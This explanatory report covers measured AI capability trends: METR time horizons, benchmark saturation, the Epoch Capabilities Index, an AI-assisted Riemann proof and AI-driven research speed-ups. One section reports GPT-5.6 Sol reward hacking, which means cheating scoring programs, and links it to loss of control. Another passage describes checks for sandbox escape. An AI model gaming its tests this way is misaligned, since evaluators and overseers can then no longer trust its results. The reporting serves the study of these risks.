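The horizon rose from 2 seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for its o3, released in 2025. Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date and found that the horizon had doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

METR's researchers also read transcripts of failed runs to see what had changed. In 12 of 31 failures, a GPT-4 model from 2023 had kept repeating an action that didn't work. OpenAI's later model o1 did so in only 2 of 32, although its failures came on harder tasks. In half of its failures, o1 gave up too early. Models had become better at using tools and recovering from mistakes, but they still struggled when they had no clear feedback or had to seek out information.

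In January 2026 METR released version 1.1, with 228 tasks instead of 170, and remeasured 14 models. The table gives some of its results, along with the figures for Claude Opus 4.6 that Lee reported.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
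| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

The new tasks made recent progress look faster. METR calculated doubling times over three periods, and the choice of tasks substantially changed the results for the two shorter periods but had no effect on the result for the longest.

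| Models released since | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

(For models from before 2023, METR reused its old estimates in both columns.)

Two months later METR found a mistake in its curve-fitting. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that the correction cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed earlier ones less. A 20% cut equals about a month of progress at the fastest rate in the table. More worryingly, as models solved nearly all the tasks, the results depended more and more on how the analysts fitted the curve.

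In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra describes how quickly her forecast came to look too low. Early in 2026 she predicted a 24-hour horizon by the end of the year, with a 20% chance that it would be below about 15 hours. A month later METR measured Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, and by May Mythos Preview had passed 15 hours. Cotra didn't take the 12-hour figure literally, and Lee reports that METR's David Rein also stressed how noisy the measurement was.

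METR needed harder tasks, and on 20 November 2026 it published results from a new set, TH2. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) focuses on abilities that could speed up AI research. Some of the new tasks would take people far longer than any in the earlier sets. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons double roughly every 3.6 months. That is about 110 days, slower than January's 89 days but almost twice as fast as the long-run trend.

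A rough check supports the new figure. If the horizon rose from 12 hours with Opus 4.6 in February to 40 hours with Astra in September, it doubled 1.7 times in seven months, or once every four months. But this result depends heavily on the 12-hour estimate. If Opus 4.6's true horizon was 5 hours, the doubling time was only 2.3 months, and if it was 66 hours, there was no growth.

Kwa and colleagues give a reason to trust the trend more than any single point on it. If the tasks happen to be easy for AI, every model's horizon rises together, so the slope barely changes. This holds only when the models are tested on the same tasks, so it doesn't apply to comparisons between a horizon from version 1.1 and one from TH2.

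METR also doesn't measure every important model. A single evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks, and models such as Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 had no published horizon months after their release. A jump or a pause on the chart may therefore reflect which models METR measured.

### Whose hours, and which tasks

Version 1.1 contained 31 tasks that METR expected to take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the rest, so the best models of 2026 were at the part of the scale with the fewest real measurements. METR acknowledges this and calls its intervals "still very wide", although they had narrowed. With the new tasks, the upper limit for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times.

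Even the times METR measured are uncertain. Of the 558 human attempts at tasks longer than about a minute in the 2025 paper, only 286 succeeded, and METR excluded the failures when it calculated how long tasks take. If the people who succeeded were also the fastest, the method underestimates how long hard tasks would take a typical professional.

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the human testers were a very small, biased sample of the researchers' own peers, and that the chart provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. The choice of people matters a lot in METR's own data. Kwa and colleagues gave contractors some software problems from METR's internal projects, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained that code. By that ratio, a 16-hour task for a contractor might take a maintainer from about 50 minutes to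 a little over 3 hours. METR answers that its hours measure how long a task would take a newly hired employee or a freelancer with no background in the project. That definition is clear, but "a 16-hour task" sounds far more impressive to someone who pictures an expert spending two days on familiar work.

Witkin also objects that the tasks are artificial, citing METR's own list of ways they differ from real work. A computer can score every task. None involves working with or against other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and few have serious consequences for a single mistake. METR tested whether these differences matter by rating its longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness". Models did worse on messy tasks than on tidy ones of the same length, but they improved at similar rates on both.

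This is good evidence against the idea that progress happens only on the tidiest problems. It isn't conclusive, because a computer could score even the messiest of these tasks. METR later found that AI agents did substantially worse when it judged their output as a whole than when a program scored it. Naam's comparison with real research inside OpenAI supports this finding.

METR has found similar exponential growth in other fields, but the horizons themselves differ, and it expects them to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. Even within software, the choice of tasks can change the result. When METR moved from its original task set to version 1.1, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, and the horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. The models were the same, so the changes came mainly from the tasks, and partly from random variation between runs.

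Kwa and colleagues found that time horizons doubled about every 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from public software projects, compared with every 143 days for recent models on their own tasks. They suspect that the people who estimated the SWE-bench problems' lengths underestimated the easiest ones, which would make older models look worse and the trend look steeper.

### When a model cheats

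A model can get a passing mark without doing the task, for instance by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. Researchers call this reward hacking. METR uses automatic searches and language models to find suspicious runs, which several people then review to decide whether to change the score.

In June 2026, METR's time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it counted cheating. The horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. An intermediate treatment gave 71 hours. The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. That is a difference of 4.6 doublings, or more than 16 months of progress at one doubling every 3.6 months. METR did not consider any of these figures robust.

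None of the three answers suits every use of the horizon. An employer who needs working software should count cheating as failure. Someone who wants to know what the model *could* do learns little from a run in which it cheated, since the model might have been able to do the task honestly. But if the model cheats mainly on the hardest tasks, leaving those runs out makes its horizon too long, because the remaining tasks are easier.

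The cheating is also evidence about the loss-of-control scenario, because it shows a tendency to do something other than what the testers wanted. A time horizon can't show that tendency. It measures a capability that an AI would probably need to do serious damage on its own. Cheating on a test is still far from resisting human control, but as people hand over longer work, they will find it harder to notice when an AI has taken a shortcut.

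### Tasks that need judgment

METR's November update also covered work that is hard to grade. Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. This has worked well in coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answers. It is harder to apply to decisions such as which line of research to pursue, because the outcome may take months to become clear and experts may still disagree about it.

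Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two of these tasks. In one, models designed new tests of AI. METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Even so, Newsroom America also reports that newer models, such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, improved at designing tests. METR rated them "borderline above the bar", and rated models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar". The newer rating is hard to reconcile with the verdict that no design was useful, unless a design can be nearly good enough by METR's scoring and still not be worth using. The improvement can't be turned into a doubling time, because nobody knows how far apart the two grades are. Matt Putz,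 who co-wrote the update, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the attempt and wasn't surprised that models fell short.

METR had already tried measuring open-ended research in money instead of time. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR's "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which a person and an AI would achieve the same improvement. The AI would achieve more than the person on a smaller budget and less on a larger one. METR tried this measure in July 2026 on a public contest in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. The volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes since May 2024.

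METR estimated that each further 1% speed-up took a person about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour, but stressed that this figure was very uncertain. Six AI models could each spend up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 achieved speed-ups of about 1% and 1.5%, while the gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be random noise. The models' expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. The contest's maintainer thought that about 70% of the models' ideas could be used, but found many unoriginal.

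A computer can check the result exactly in this contest, so the hard part was finding something worth trying. The Decoder reports that METR had seen the same pattern before, with AI agents solving simple, low-budget problems faster than people but falling behind as the budget and difficulty rise. If that persists, AI could write nearly all of a research team's code while people still have to choose the direction. Time horizons on checkable tasks would then keep doubling, but AI still couldn't run the research on its own.

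### From a horizon to a date

If the trend continues, AI will be able to do tasks that take a person a working year, or about 2,000 hours, in June 2028 or June 2030, depending on the doubling time. Those dates count from May 2026, when METR published the 16-hour figure for Mythos Preview. Going from 16 hours to 2,000 is a 125-fold increase, or seven doublings, which takes 25 months at 3.6 months per doubling and 49 months at seven months per doubling.

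In 2025 Kwa and colleagues made the same calculation for one working month, or 167 hours, because new employees typically need about that long to learn how a company works and start being useful. If the horizon kept doubling every seven months, they expected AI to reach one month around mid-2029, with an 80% interval from mid-2028 to mid-2030. They added that it could happen as early as the beginning of 2027 if the faster growth of 2024 and 2025 continued, though they had little confidence in a trend based on seven models. So far, progress has been closer to the faster trend. One month is about two doublings from Astra's 40 hours, so AI would reach it in the first half of 2027 at the latest rate.

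There is no agreed time horizon that would count as superintelligence, and the predicted arrival date depends heavily on which one we choose. The last row of the table is based on Google DeepMind's demanding definition of superintelligence, simplified to 10,000 experts.

| Threshold | Human hours | Doublings from 16 hours | Date at 3.6 months each | Date at 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A working month | 167 | 3.4 | May 2027 | May 2028 |
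| A working year | 2,000 | 7.0 | June 2028 | June 2030 |
| A forty-year career | 80,000 | 12.3 | January 2030 | July 2033 |
| 10,000 experts for ten years | 200 million | 23.6 | June 2033 | February 2040 |

Even a large error in the starting point would shift these dates by only a year or two. If METR has overstated every horizon by a factor of ten, the dates in the faster column become 12 months later and those in the slower column 23 months later. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% lowers the starting horizon to 3 hours 6 minutes and adds eight or nine months at the faster rate. Requiring 99% adds 28 months, but that estimate extends a logistic curve far beyond the evidence.

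The threshold is a more serious problem, because hours may be the wrong unit for it. METR doesn't count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, since many people could solve them at the same time. Much of what 10,000 experts do in ten years could also be divided up, so their joint effort may amount to a task far shorter than 200 million hours. The scale also measures quality only against a pass mark set by ordinary professionals, so even a very long horizon wouldn't show that an AI could outdo the best engineers, let alone the best historians or diplomats.

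Second Thoughts therefore argued in May 2025 that METR's study provided little evidence about when AGI would arrive, except against the most aggressive forecasts. The evidence against those forecasts relied on a doubling time of about seven months, and it is weaker now that the doubling time is close to half that.

Kwa and colleagues note that an AI able to do any task a person can, however long, would have an infinite time horizon. A strictly exponential trend would never reach that point, because a quantity that doubles at regular intervals always stays finite. A hyperbolic trend could reach it, since a hyperbola rises to infinity on a particular date. METR found that an exponential fitted its data much better than a hyperbola did, but the comparison used models released up to March 2025, when the longest horizon was about an hour.

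## Benchmarks that were solved within months

METR needed harder tasks in 2026 because the best models had completed nearly all the old ones. Researchers call a benchmark saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer distinguishes between them. Two well-known benchmarks became saturated, or nearly so, in little more than a year. On FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, the best score rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games, the best score rose from 0.50% to 62.7% in under six months, or to 99.9% with different test software.

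### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, runs the ARC-AGI tests. In the first two versions, a model sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. In ARC-AGI-3, it plays turn-based games without being told the rules or the aim. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) describes the six games of a preview version. Each game had eight to ten levels, and every level added something new, so a player couldn't just repeat what had worked before. One game in the full version, tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols.

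According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation first tested the games on about 500 members of the public who were not selected for puzzle skill. People could solve every game. For each level, the human baseline is the median number of actions among the players who finished it. A model loses marks if it needs many more actions than that, so it can't get a top score by trying everything.

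*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the games, called them the only unsaturated test of general agentic intelligence as of March 2026. An April revision gave the best score as 0.50%. In July, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported a score of 30.2%. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) gives the scores that the foundation published on 4 December.

| Model | Date of result | Standard software | With the developer's memory features |
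|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 0.50% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December 2026 | 81.2% | – |

The two columns of scores differ in what information the model retains. With the standard software, it can save notes but loses its private reasoning after each action. The developer's version keeps that reasoning and summarises the history when it gets long. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) showed GPT-5.6 Sol solving all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reported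 ARC Prize's reply that only a common setup allows a fair comparison. ARC Prize now publishes both scores.

With the standard software, GPT-6 Astra scored anywhere from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on how much reasoning it used, but with its memory features it scored at least 96.7% at every setting. Much of the gap between 62.7% and 99.9% therefore probably comes from how well Astra keeps notes, and little from how well it works out the games. The higher score is the better guide to what AI can do in practice, since developers can give their own products these features, but a comparison between two models needs the same setup for both. Many news outlets compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, even though the scores came from different setups. TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that it did this too, and gives the proper comparison as 62.7% against 7.8%.

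With the memory features, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected AI to keep needing more actions than people even after it could finish the games. The baseline comes from ordinary people playing a game for the first time, so beating it is far from outdoing the best humans, as superintelligence would have to.

### Research mathematics with checkable answers

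Epoch AI commissioned the FrontierMath problems from mathematicians and keeps most of them secret so that models can't learn the answers in advance. Every problem has a definite answer, such as a number, that a program can check. Tier 4, the hardest part, began with 50 problems, and the best model solved two or three of them.

In June 2026 Epoch released a corrected version of FrontierMath with 43 Tier 4 problems. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that the update addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected Tier 4 set, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds to 98%. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), the model then solved the one problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

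The rise from 5% to 97.6% is approximate because the two scores come from different sets of problems. But the corrections can't explain most of it. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems were faulty and the best model of 2025 had answered all of them correctly without getting credit, its true score would still have been below 50%.

### Tests made to be failed

Scores on a new benchmark usually start very low because its designers choose tasks that current models fail. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes every version of ARC as "easy for humans, hard for AI". A score of 0.50% therefore shows mainly that the designers succeeded in finding such tasks. It doesn't measure how much progress AI needs to pass the test, let alone to become superintelligent. If the designers had found a different weakness, scores might have stayed low for years.

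The first ARC test did last for years. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that scores stayed below 20% from 2019 until 2024, when a contest with a $600,000 prize attracted more than 1,430 teams. By July 2026, Claude Opus 5 was scoring 97.5% on that test and 90.4% on its successor. Benchmark designers have to use tasks they can score, and developers can train models on similar tasks scored the same way. Keeping the questions secret doesn't prevent this, because developers can write thousands of similar ones. The ARC-AGI-3 paper warns that even careful sets of fixed puzzles become vulnerable once developers train models on data that targets them.

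Anthropic didn't explain Opus 5's jump to 30.2%, but The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* considers targeted training a plausible cause and notes that independent tests showed smaller gains. The prizes also encourage people to aim at the test. ARC Prize (2026) set up a $37,500 milestone prize for the top open-source solutions, and Tufa Labs came first with a small model that plays the games by writing and running Python code. By December the group's entry had reached 72.56%. Faisal reports that a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2. A model that small is far from a general-purpose AI, so a respectable score doesn't require much generality.

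Training for a test can still produce an ability useful elsewhere. For example, exploring an unfamiliar program and working out its rules is valuable in many jobs. To find out whether a model has learned the ability or only the style of the test, researchers have to give it tasks that its developers didn't have in mind.

### Faulty questions at the top of the scale

Errors in a benchmark matter much more once models pass most of it. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, the set of real software problems that METR had also used. *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, in The Decoder, reports that OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed, 27.6% of the set. At least 59.4% of those problems had tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that frontier models had seen some of the benchmark's problems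 in training.

At least 82 of the 500 problems are faulty, so a programmer who solved everything correctly could score as low as 84%. A model that had memorised the original fixes could score higher, because the tests accept those fixes. Gains above 84% may therefore reflect better memory rather than better programming. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark was no longer useful as a measure of coding ability, and Epoch rated it "Flawed" in September. In late November thezvi noted that Epoch's reviews had found severe problems in several common benchmarks.

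### One scale for many benchmarks

Since every benchmark is useful only for a while, a long record of progress has to combine many of them. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) does this with a method from educational testing called item response theory. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's ability and the benchmark's difficulty:

*p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*s*(*A* − *D*))).

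Here *p* is the model's score as a fraction, *A* is its ability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *s* is how steeply scores rise with ability. When *A* equals *D*, the model scores 50%. METR fits the same kind of curve but measures difficulty in human working time. Epoch has no outside measure of difficulty, so a computer searches for the values of *A*, *D* and *s* that together come closest to reproducing all the known scores.

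In an invented example, two benchmarks each have a slope of 0.2, but the easier one has a difficulty of 140 and the harder one 155.

| Model's ability | Score on the easier benchmark | Score on the harder benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 126 | 6% | 0.3% |
| 150 | 88% | 27% |
| 160 | 98% | 73% |

The step from 150 to 160 adds 10 percentage points on the easier benchmark and 46 on the harder one, although the gain in ability is the same. The table also shows how Epoch can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. If the weakest model was tested only on the easier benchmark and the strongest only on the harder one, Epoch can compare each of them with the middle model, which was tested on both.

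Ability estimates become more sensitive to single answers as scores approach 100%. On a benchmark of 43 problems with a slope of 0.2, going from 21 correct answers to 22 raises the estimated ability by half a point. Going from 41 to 42 raises it by 3.6 points, and a perfect score gives no finite estimate. Faulty problems can instead make the estimate too low. If a tenth of the problems are impossible to pass, this formula will never place a model more than 11 points above the benchmark's difficulty, however able the model is.

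The best score was 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023, 142.3 for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score had grown about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at roughly 15 points a year. A later Epoch analysis, with data up to September 2026, estimated the rate since September 2024 at 14 points a year. Anthropic and OpenAI have made their own versions of the index.

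A steady rise on this scale can saturate a benchmark suddenly. To go from 5% to 97.6% on a benchmark with a slope of 0.4, a model has to gain about 17 points, which takes 14 months at 14 points a year. Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4 made that rise in 14 months, which doesn't require any acceleration in AI progress if its problems were similar enough in difficulty to give it that slope. ARC-AGI-3 is harder to explain this way. At the same slope and pace, the rise from 0.50% to 62.7% would have taken about a year, but it took less than half that time. Either its slope is much steeper, or models improved unusually fast at this kind of task, perhaps because developers were training for it.

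The scale's zero and the size of a point are arbitrary. Adding 100 to every ability and difficulty, or doubling them all and halving the slopes, wouldn't change the benchmark scores that the formula predicts. Epoch fixed the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. Astra's 167 therefore doesn't mean that it is a third more capable than GPT-4. Points are also harder to picture than METR's hours. If the trend continues, the best model will score about 181 in September 2027, but no one knows what such a model could do outside the benchmarks, or which score would amount to superintelligence.

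### The proofs of autumn 2026

An unsolved problem in mathematics avoids some of the faults of a benchmark. Nobody selected it for being too hard for AI models, and no developer could train on the answer. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, the same one behind its claim about the Navier–Stokes equations. *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*, also from TNW, reports that many come with proofs that a computer can check. OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors, so not all 722 can be counted as established theorems. It would also help to know how many problems the model attempted, because a long list of successes can come from a high success rate or from many attempts.

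The evidence for the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis is much stronger than a newsletter report. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, is a claim about where a certain function equals zero, which determines how evenly the prime numbers are spread. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had developed with an internal version of Claude over about six weeks. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for writing proofs. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the ones before. As Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains, several people have written versions of the kernel in different languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to be in another.

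A day later, the organisation that develops Lean and the one that supports Mathlib, its main library of mathematics, certified the proof. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that they ran several independent checkers on an exported copy, so that any malicious code in the original files could not interfere. A valid proof can also pass such checks but prove the wrong statement. That is unlikely here, because *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had already added a statement of the hypothesis to Mathlib. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved the same statement.

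Other mathematicians have since added to the evidence. Five days after the announcement, Anthropic researchers used Claude to cut the proof to about 76,000 lines. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo and Andrew Sutherland of MIT ran their own checks, and Rubinstein found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026). Rubinstein is also writing an account for human readers, which had reached 265 pages in late November and was still incomplete. (The figure of 250,000 pages that many news outlets repeated was a joke, for which Alpöge apologised.)

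The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a proof, hasn't decided whether to award the prize. The institute's rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). The proof is very likely correct, but the Oxford mathematician James Maynard pointed out that no human fully understands it yet. Mathematicians therefore can't yet say how original its ideas are. The account of Claude's contribution comes mainly from Alpöge, who works for the company that made Claude.

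### From theorems to laundry

Few forecasters expected the proof so soon. thezvi reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that the forecasting site Metaculus was predicting the 2040s in July and still predicting 2035 a week before the proof. The post also quotes the mathematician Terence Tao suggesting "maybe 2050" just 35 days before the announcement. These forecasts were about one theorem, but people who were this wrong about the hardest problem in a well-studied field should be less confident that other achievements are decades away.

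Yudkowsky, quoted in the same newsletter, considers the Riemann Hypothesis the one mathematical result that people had named in advance as a warning of dangerously advanced AI. A common objection to impressive results is that AI may have solved only the famous problems that happened to be easy for it. Sceptics could reasonably raise this about earlier proofs, but it doesn't apply to the Riemann Hypothesis because people chose it beforehand.

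He also expects the methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including improving AI. That is plausible for mathematical proofs written in Lean, which can check within minutes whether a step is valid. It is less certain for improving AI, because people still have to judge much of AI research, such as the test designs on which models did poorly in METR's November update.

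The contrast with physical work is even greater. Five days after the Riemann announcement, Artificial Analysis published a test in which nine frontier models controlled a simulated humanoid robot. All nine could steer it through a warehouse, but Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that none of them got any laundry into a washing machine, and that they placed five dishes in the rack in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher. Loading a washing machine isn't a cognitive task in the usual sense, so failing at it doesn't rule out superintelligence. But it does show that how hard a task is for people is a poor guide to how hard it is for AI. Writing is a fairer comparison, and thezvi still described AI as "remarkably bad" at it that month.

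When AI proves a famous theorem, we should raise our estimate of its abilities most for tasks whose results can be checked quickly and reliably, and much less for other tasks. How much closer the proof brings superintelligence depends on how far AI can get with only tasks that can be checked this way.

### When a barrier falls

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at Astra's launch that people may look back on it as the model with which AGI arrived, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Mike Knoop, a co-founder of ARC Prize, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". ARC Prize had said from the start that near-perfect scores on the games wouldn't prove AGI, which it defines as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Unlike much of life, the games have fixed rules and definite goals.

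The result is still informative even though the test has been beaten, because ARC Prize built the games around a specific weakness and its researchers publicly expected part of that weakness to last. Anyone who thought superintelligence was far off because AI could not learn an unfamiliar game as efficiently as a person has lost that reason and should now expect it sooner. Someone who had other reasons, such as AI's poor judgment in open-ended research, has learned much less from the games.

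The same skill matters for the loss-of-control scenario, because an AI acting outside human supervision would have to explore systems that nobody had explained to it, work out how they behave and make plans. Astra's scores are evidence that it can do this in small, closed worlds. The scores don't measure whether it tends to escape human control. ARC Prize did look for escape attempts when it gave Astra a sandbox for running its own code, and saw no sign of any.

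ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027. Faisal reports that it will test whether AI can create new ideas as well as apply known ones. AI may already be getting better at this. Alpöge says that Claude suggested a step in the Riemann proof that would astonish other mathematicians. Once they understand the proof, they will be able to judge whether the idea was new.

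## METR's study of whether AI is speeding up research at Anthropic

If AI can contribute new ideas to mathematics, it may also be able to contribute them to AI research. Evidence of this would tell us more about when superintelligence will arrive than a finished model's score on any test, because faster research would make every later model arrive sooner. Most existing trends come from years when people did nearly all the research, so they will underestimate future progress if AI now does a growing share of it.

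If the pace of AI progress doubled and stayed there, a six-year wait for superintelligence would shrink to three years. If the pace doubled in the first year and again in the second, the wait would be two years, because the first year would bring two years of progress at the original pace and the second would bring four. That could happen through recursive self-improvement, in which faster research produces better AI, which makes research faster still. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, examined whether this had begun at the company.

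### When the loop keeps itself going

Researchers have long used AI to improve AI. In Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, calls this "weak recursion", meaning that a technology is a key input into its own production. Weak recursion needn't lead to runaway growth, because ideas tend to get harder to find. The outcome depends on whether AI improves faster than the remaining problems get harder.

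A simple model shows where the balance lies. Software efficiency is the amount of work AI can do on a given set of computers. Let *r* be the number of times efficiency doubles each time the total research ever done doubles. To double efficiency once, total research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*), so each doubling needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much new research as the one before.

Now suppose AI does all the research and the company never adds another computer. After each doubling of efficiency, the same computers get through twice as much research per month. Each doubling therefore takes

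2^(1/*r*) / 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

times as long as the last. If *r* is 2, that is about 0.71, so progress keeps accelerating. If *r* is 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, and progress slows down even though AI is doing all the work. The dividing line is *r* = 1, where the doublings come at regular intervals.

If the first doubling takes six months, the first five take about 17 months in total when *r* is 2, 30 months when it is 1, and more than 15 years when it is 0.5. When *r* is 2, the formula predicts infinitely many doublings within 21 months, so something the model leaves out would have to stop them.

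One such limit is computing power for experiments. A thousand tireless AI researchers are of little use if they are all waiting for the same machines. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses a standard economic model of how ideas accumulate:

d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1 − β) × *E*^λ.

Here *A* is the quality of the algorithms, *E* is the effort that goes into improving them, β sets how quickly new ideas get harder to find, and λ sets how much extra effort helps. When λ is 1, *r* is 1/β. The paper counts only computing power as effort, on the assumption that the need to run experiments holds research back more than a shortage of researchers does. Under that assumption, better AI doesn't speed up research on a fixed set of computers, and the doublings always slow down.

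| *r* | Length of each doubling relative to the last, if AI labour sets the pace | The same, if computing power sets the pace |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 4 times |
| 1 | the same | 2 times |
| 2 | 0.71 times | 1.41 times |

Real companies fall in between. People still do much of the research, better AI helps plan experiments as well as run them, and companies buy more computers every month. In a July 2026 note for METR, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham introduced a paper that models whether the feedback could be strong enough to make the acceleration self-sustaining. Such models can show which factors the answer depends on, but someone still has to measure those factors inside a company.

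### Eleven weeks of access

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts their effort at the equivalent of about two and a half people working full time. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free, mostly for data analysis.

The researchers held about 15 interviews with key staff. According to METR's list, quoted in thezvi, they also saw data on unreleased models' test scores, the computing power used in different kinds of training, improvements in algorithm efficiency, staff numbers, the amount of code people wrote and spending on AI agents. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive. The Indian Express reports that the data covered three unreleased models that finished training between July and October.

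Those three models are important to the result. METR measured progress with Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index and estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic had earlier published an estimate of 1.7 alongside its model Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic hadn't released, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains. Someone who looked only at released models could still argue that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at the same pace.

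METR then combined the index with everything else it had seen. Most of the staff on the project concluded that in October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They said they wouldn't be surprised if the speedup were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times.

### What caused the speed-up

METR is confident that more computing power, the simplest explanation for faster progress, isn't the right one here. The computing power Anthropic used to train its models was growing, but no faster than before. Luisa Rodriguez, who presents METR's findings on the 80,000 Hours podcast, says that a hiring spree, a new source of data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but can't explain why it lasted.

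METR's best guess is that AI causes about 80% of the present acceleration. It thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025, so AI's share has probably grown since then. The scores began to rise faster at about the time Claude became able to write code on its own for hours, but this timing alone is weak evidence of AI's effect because many things change at a fast-growing company in any given month.

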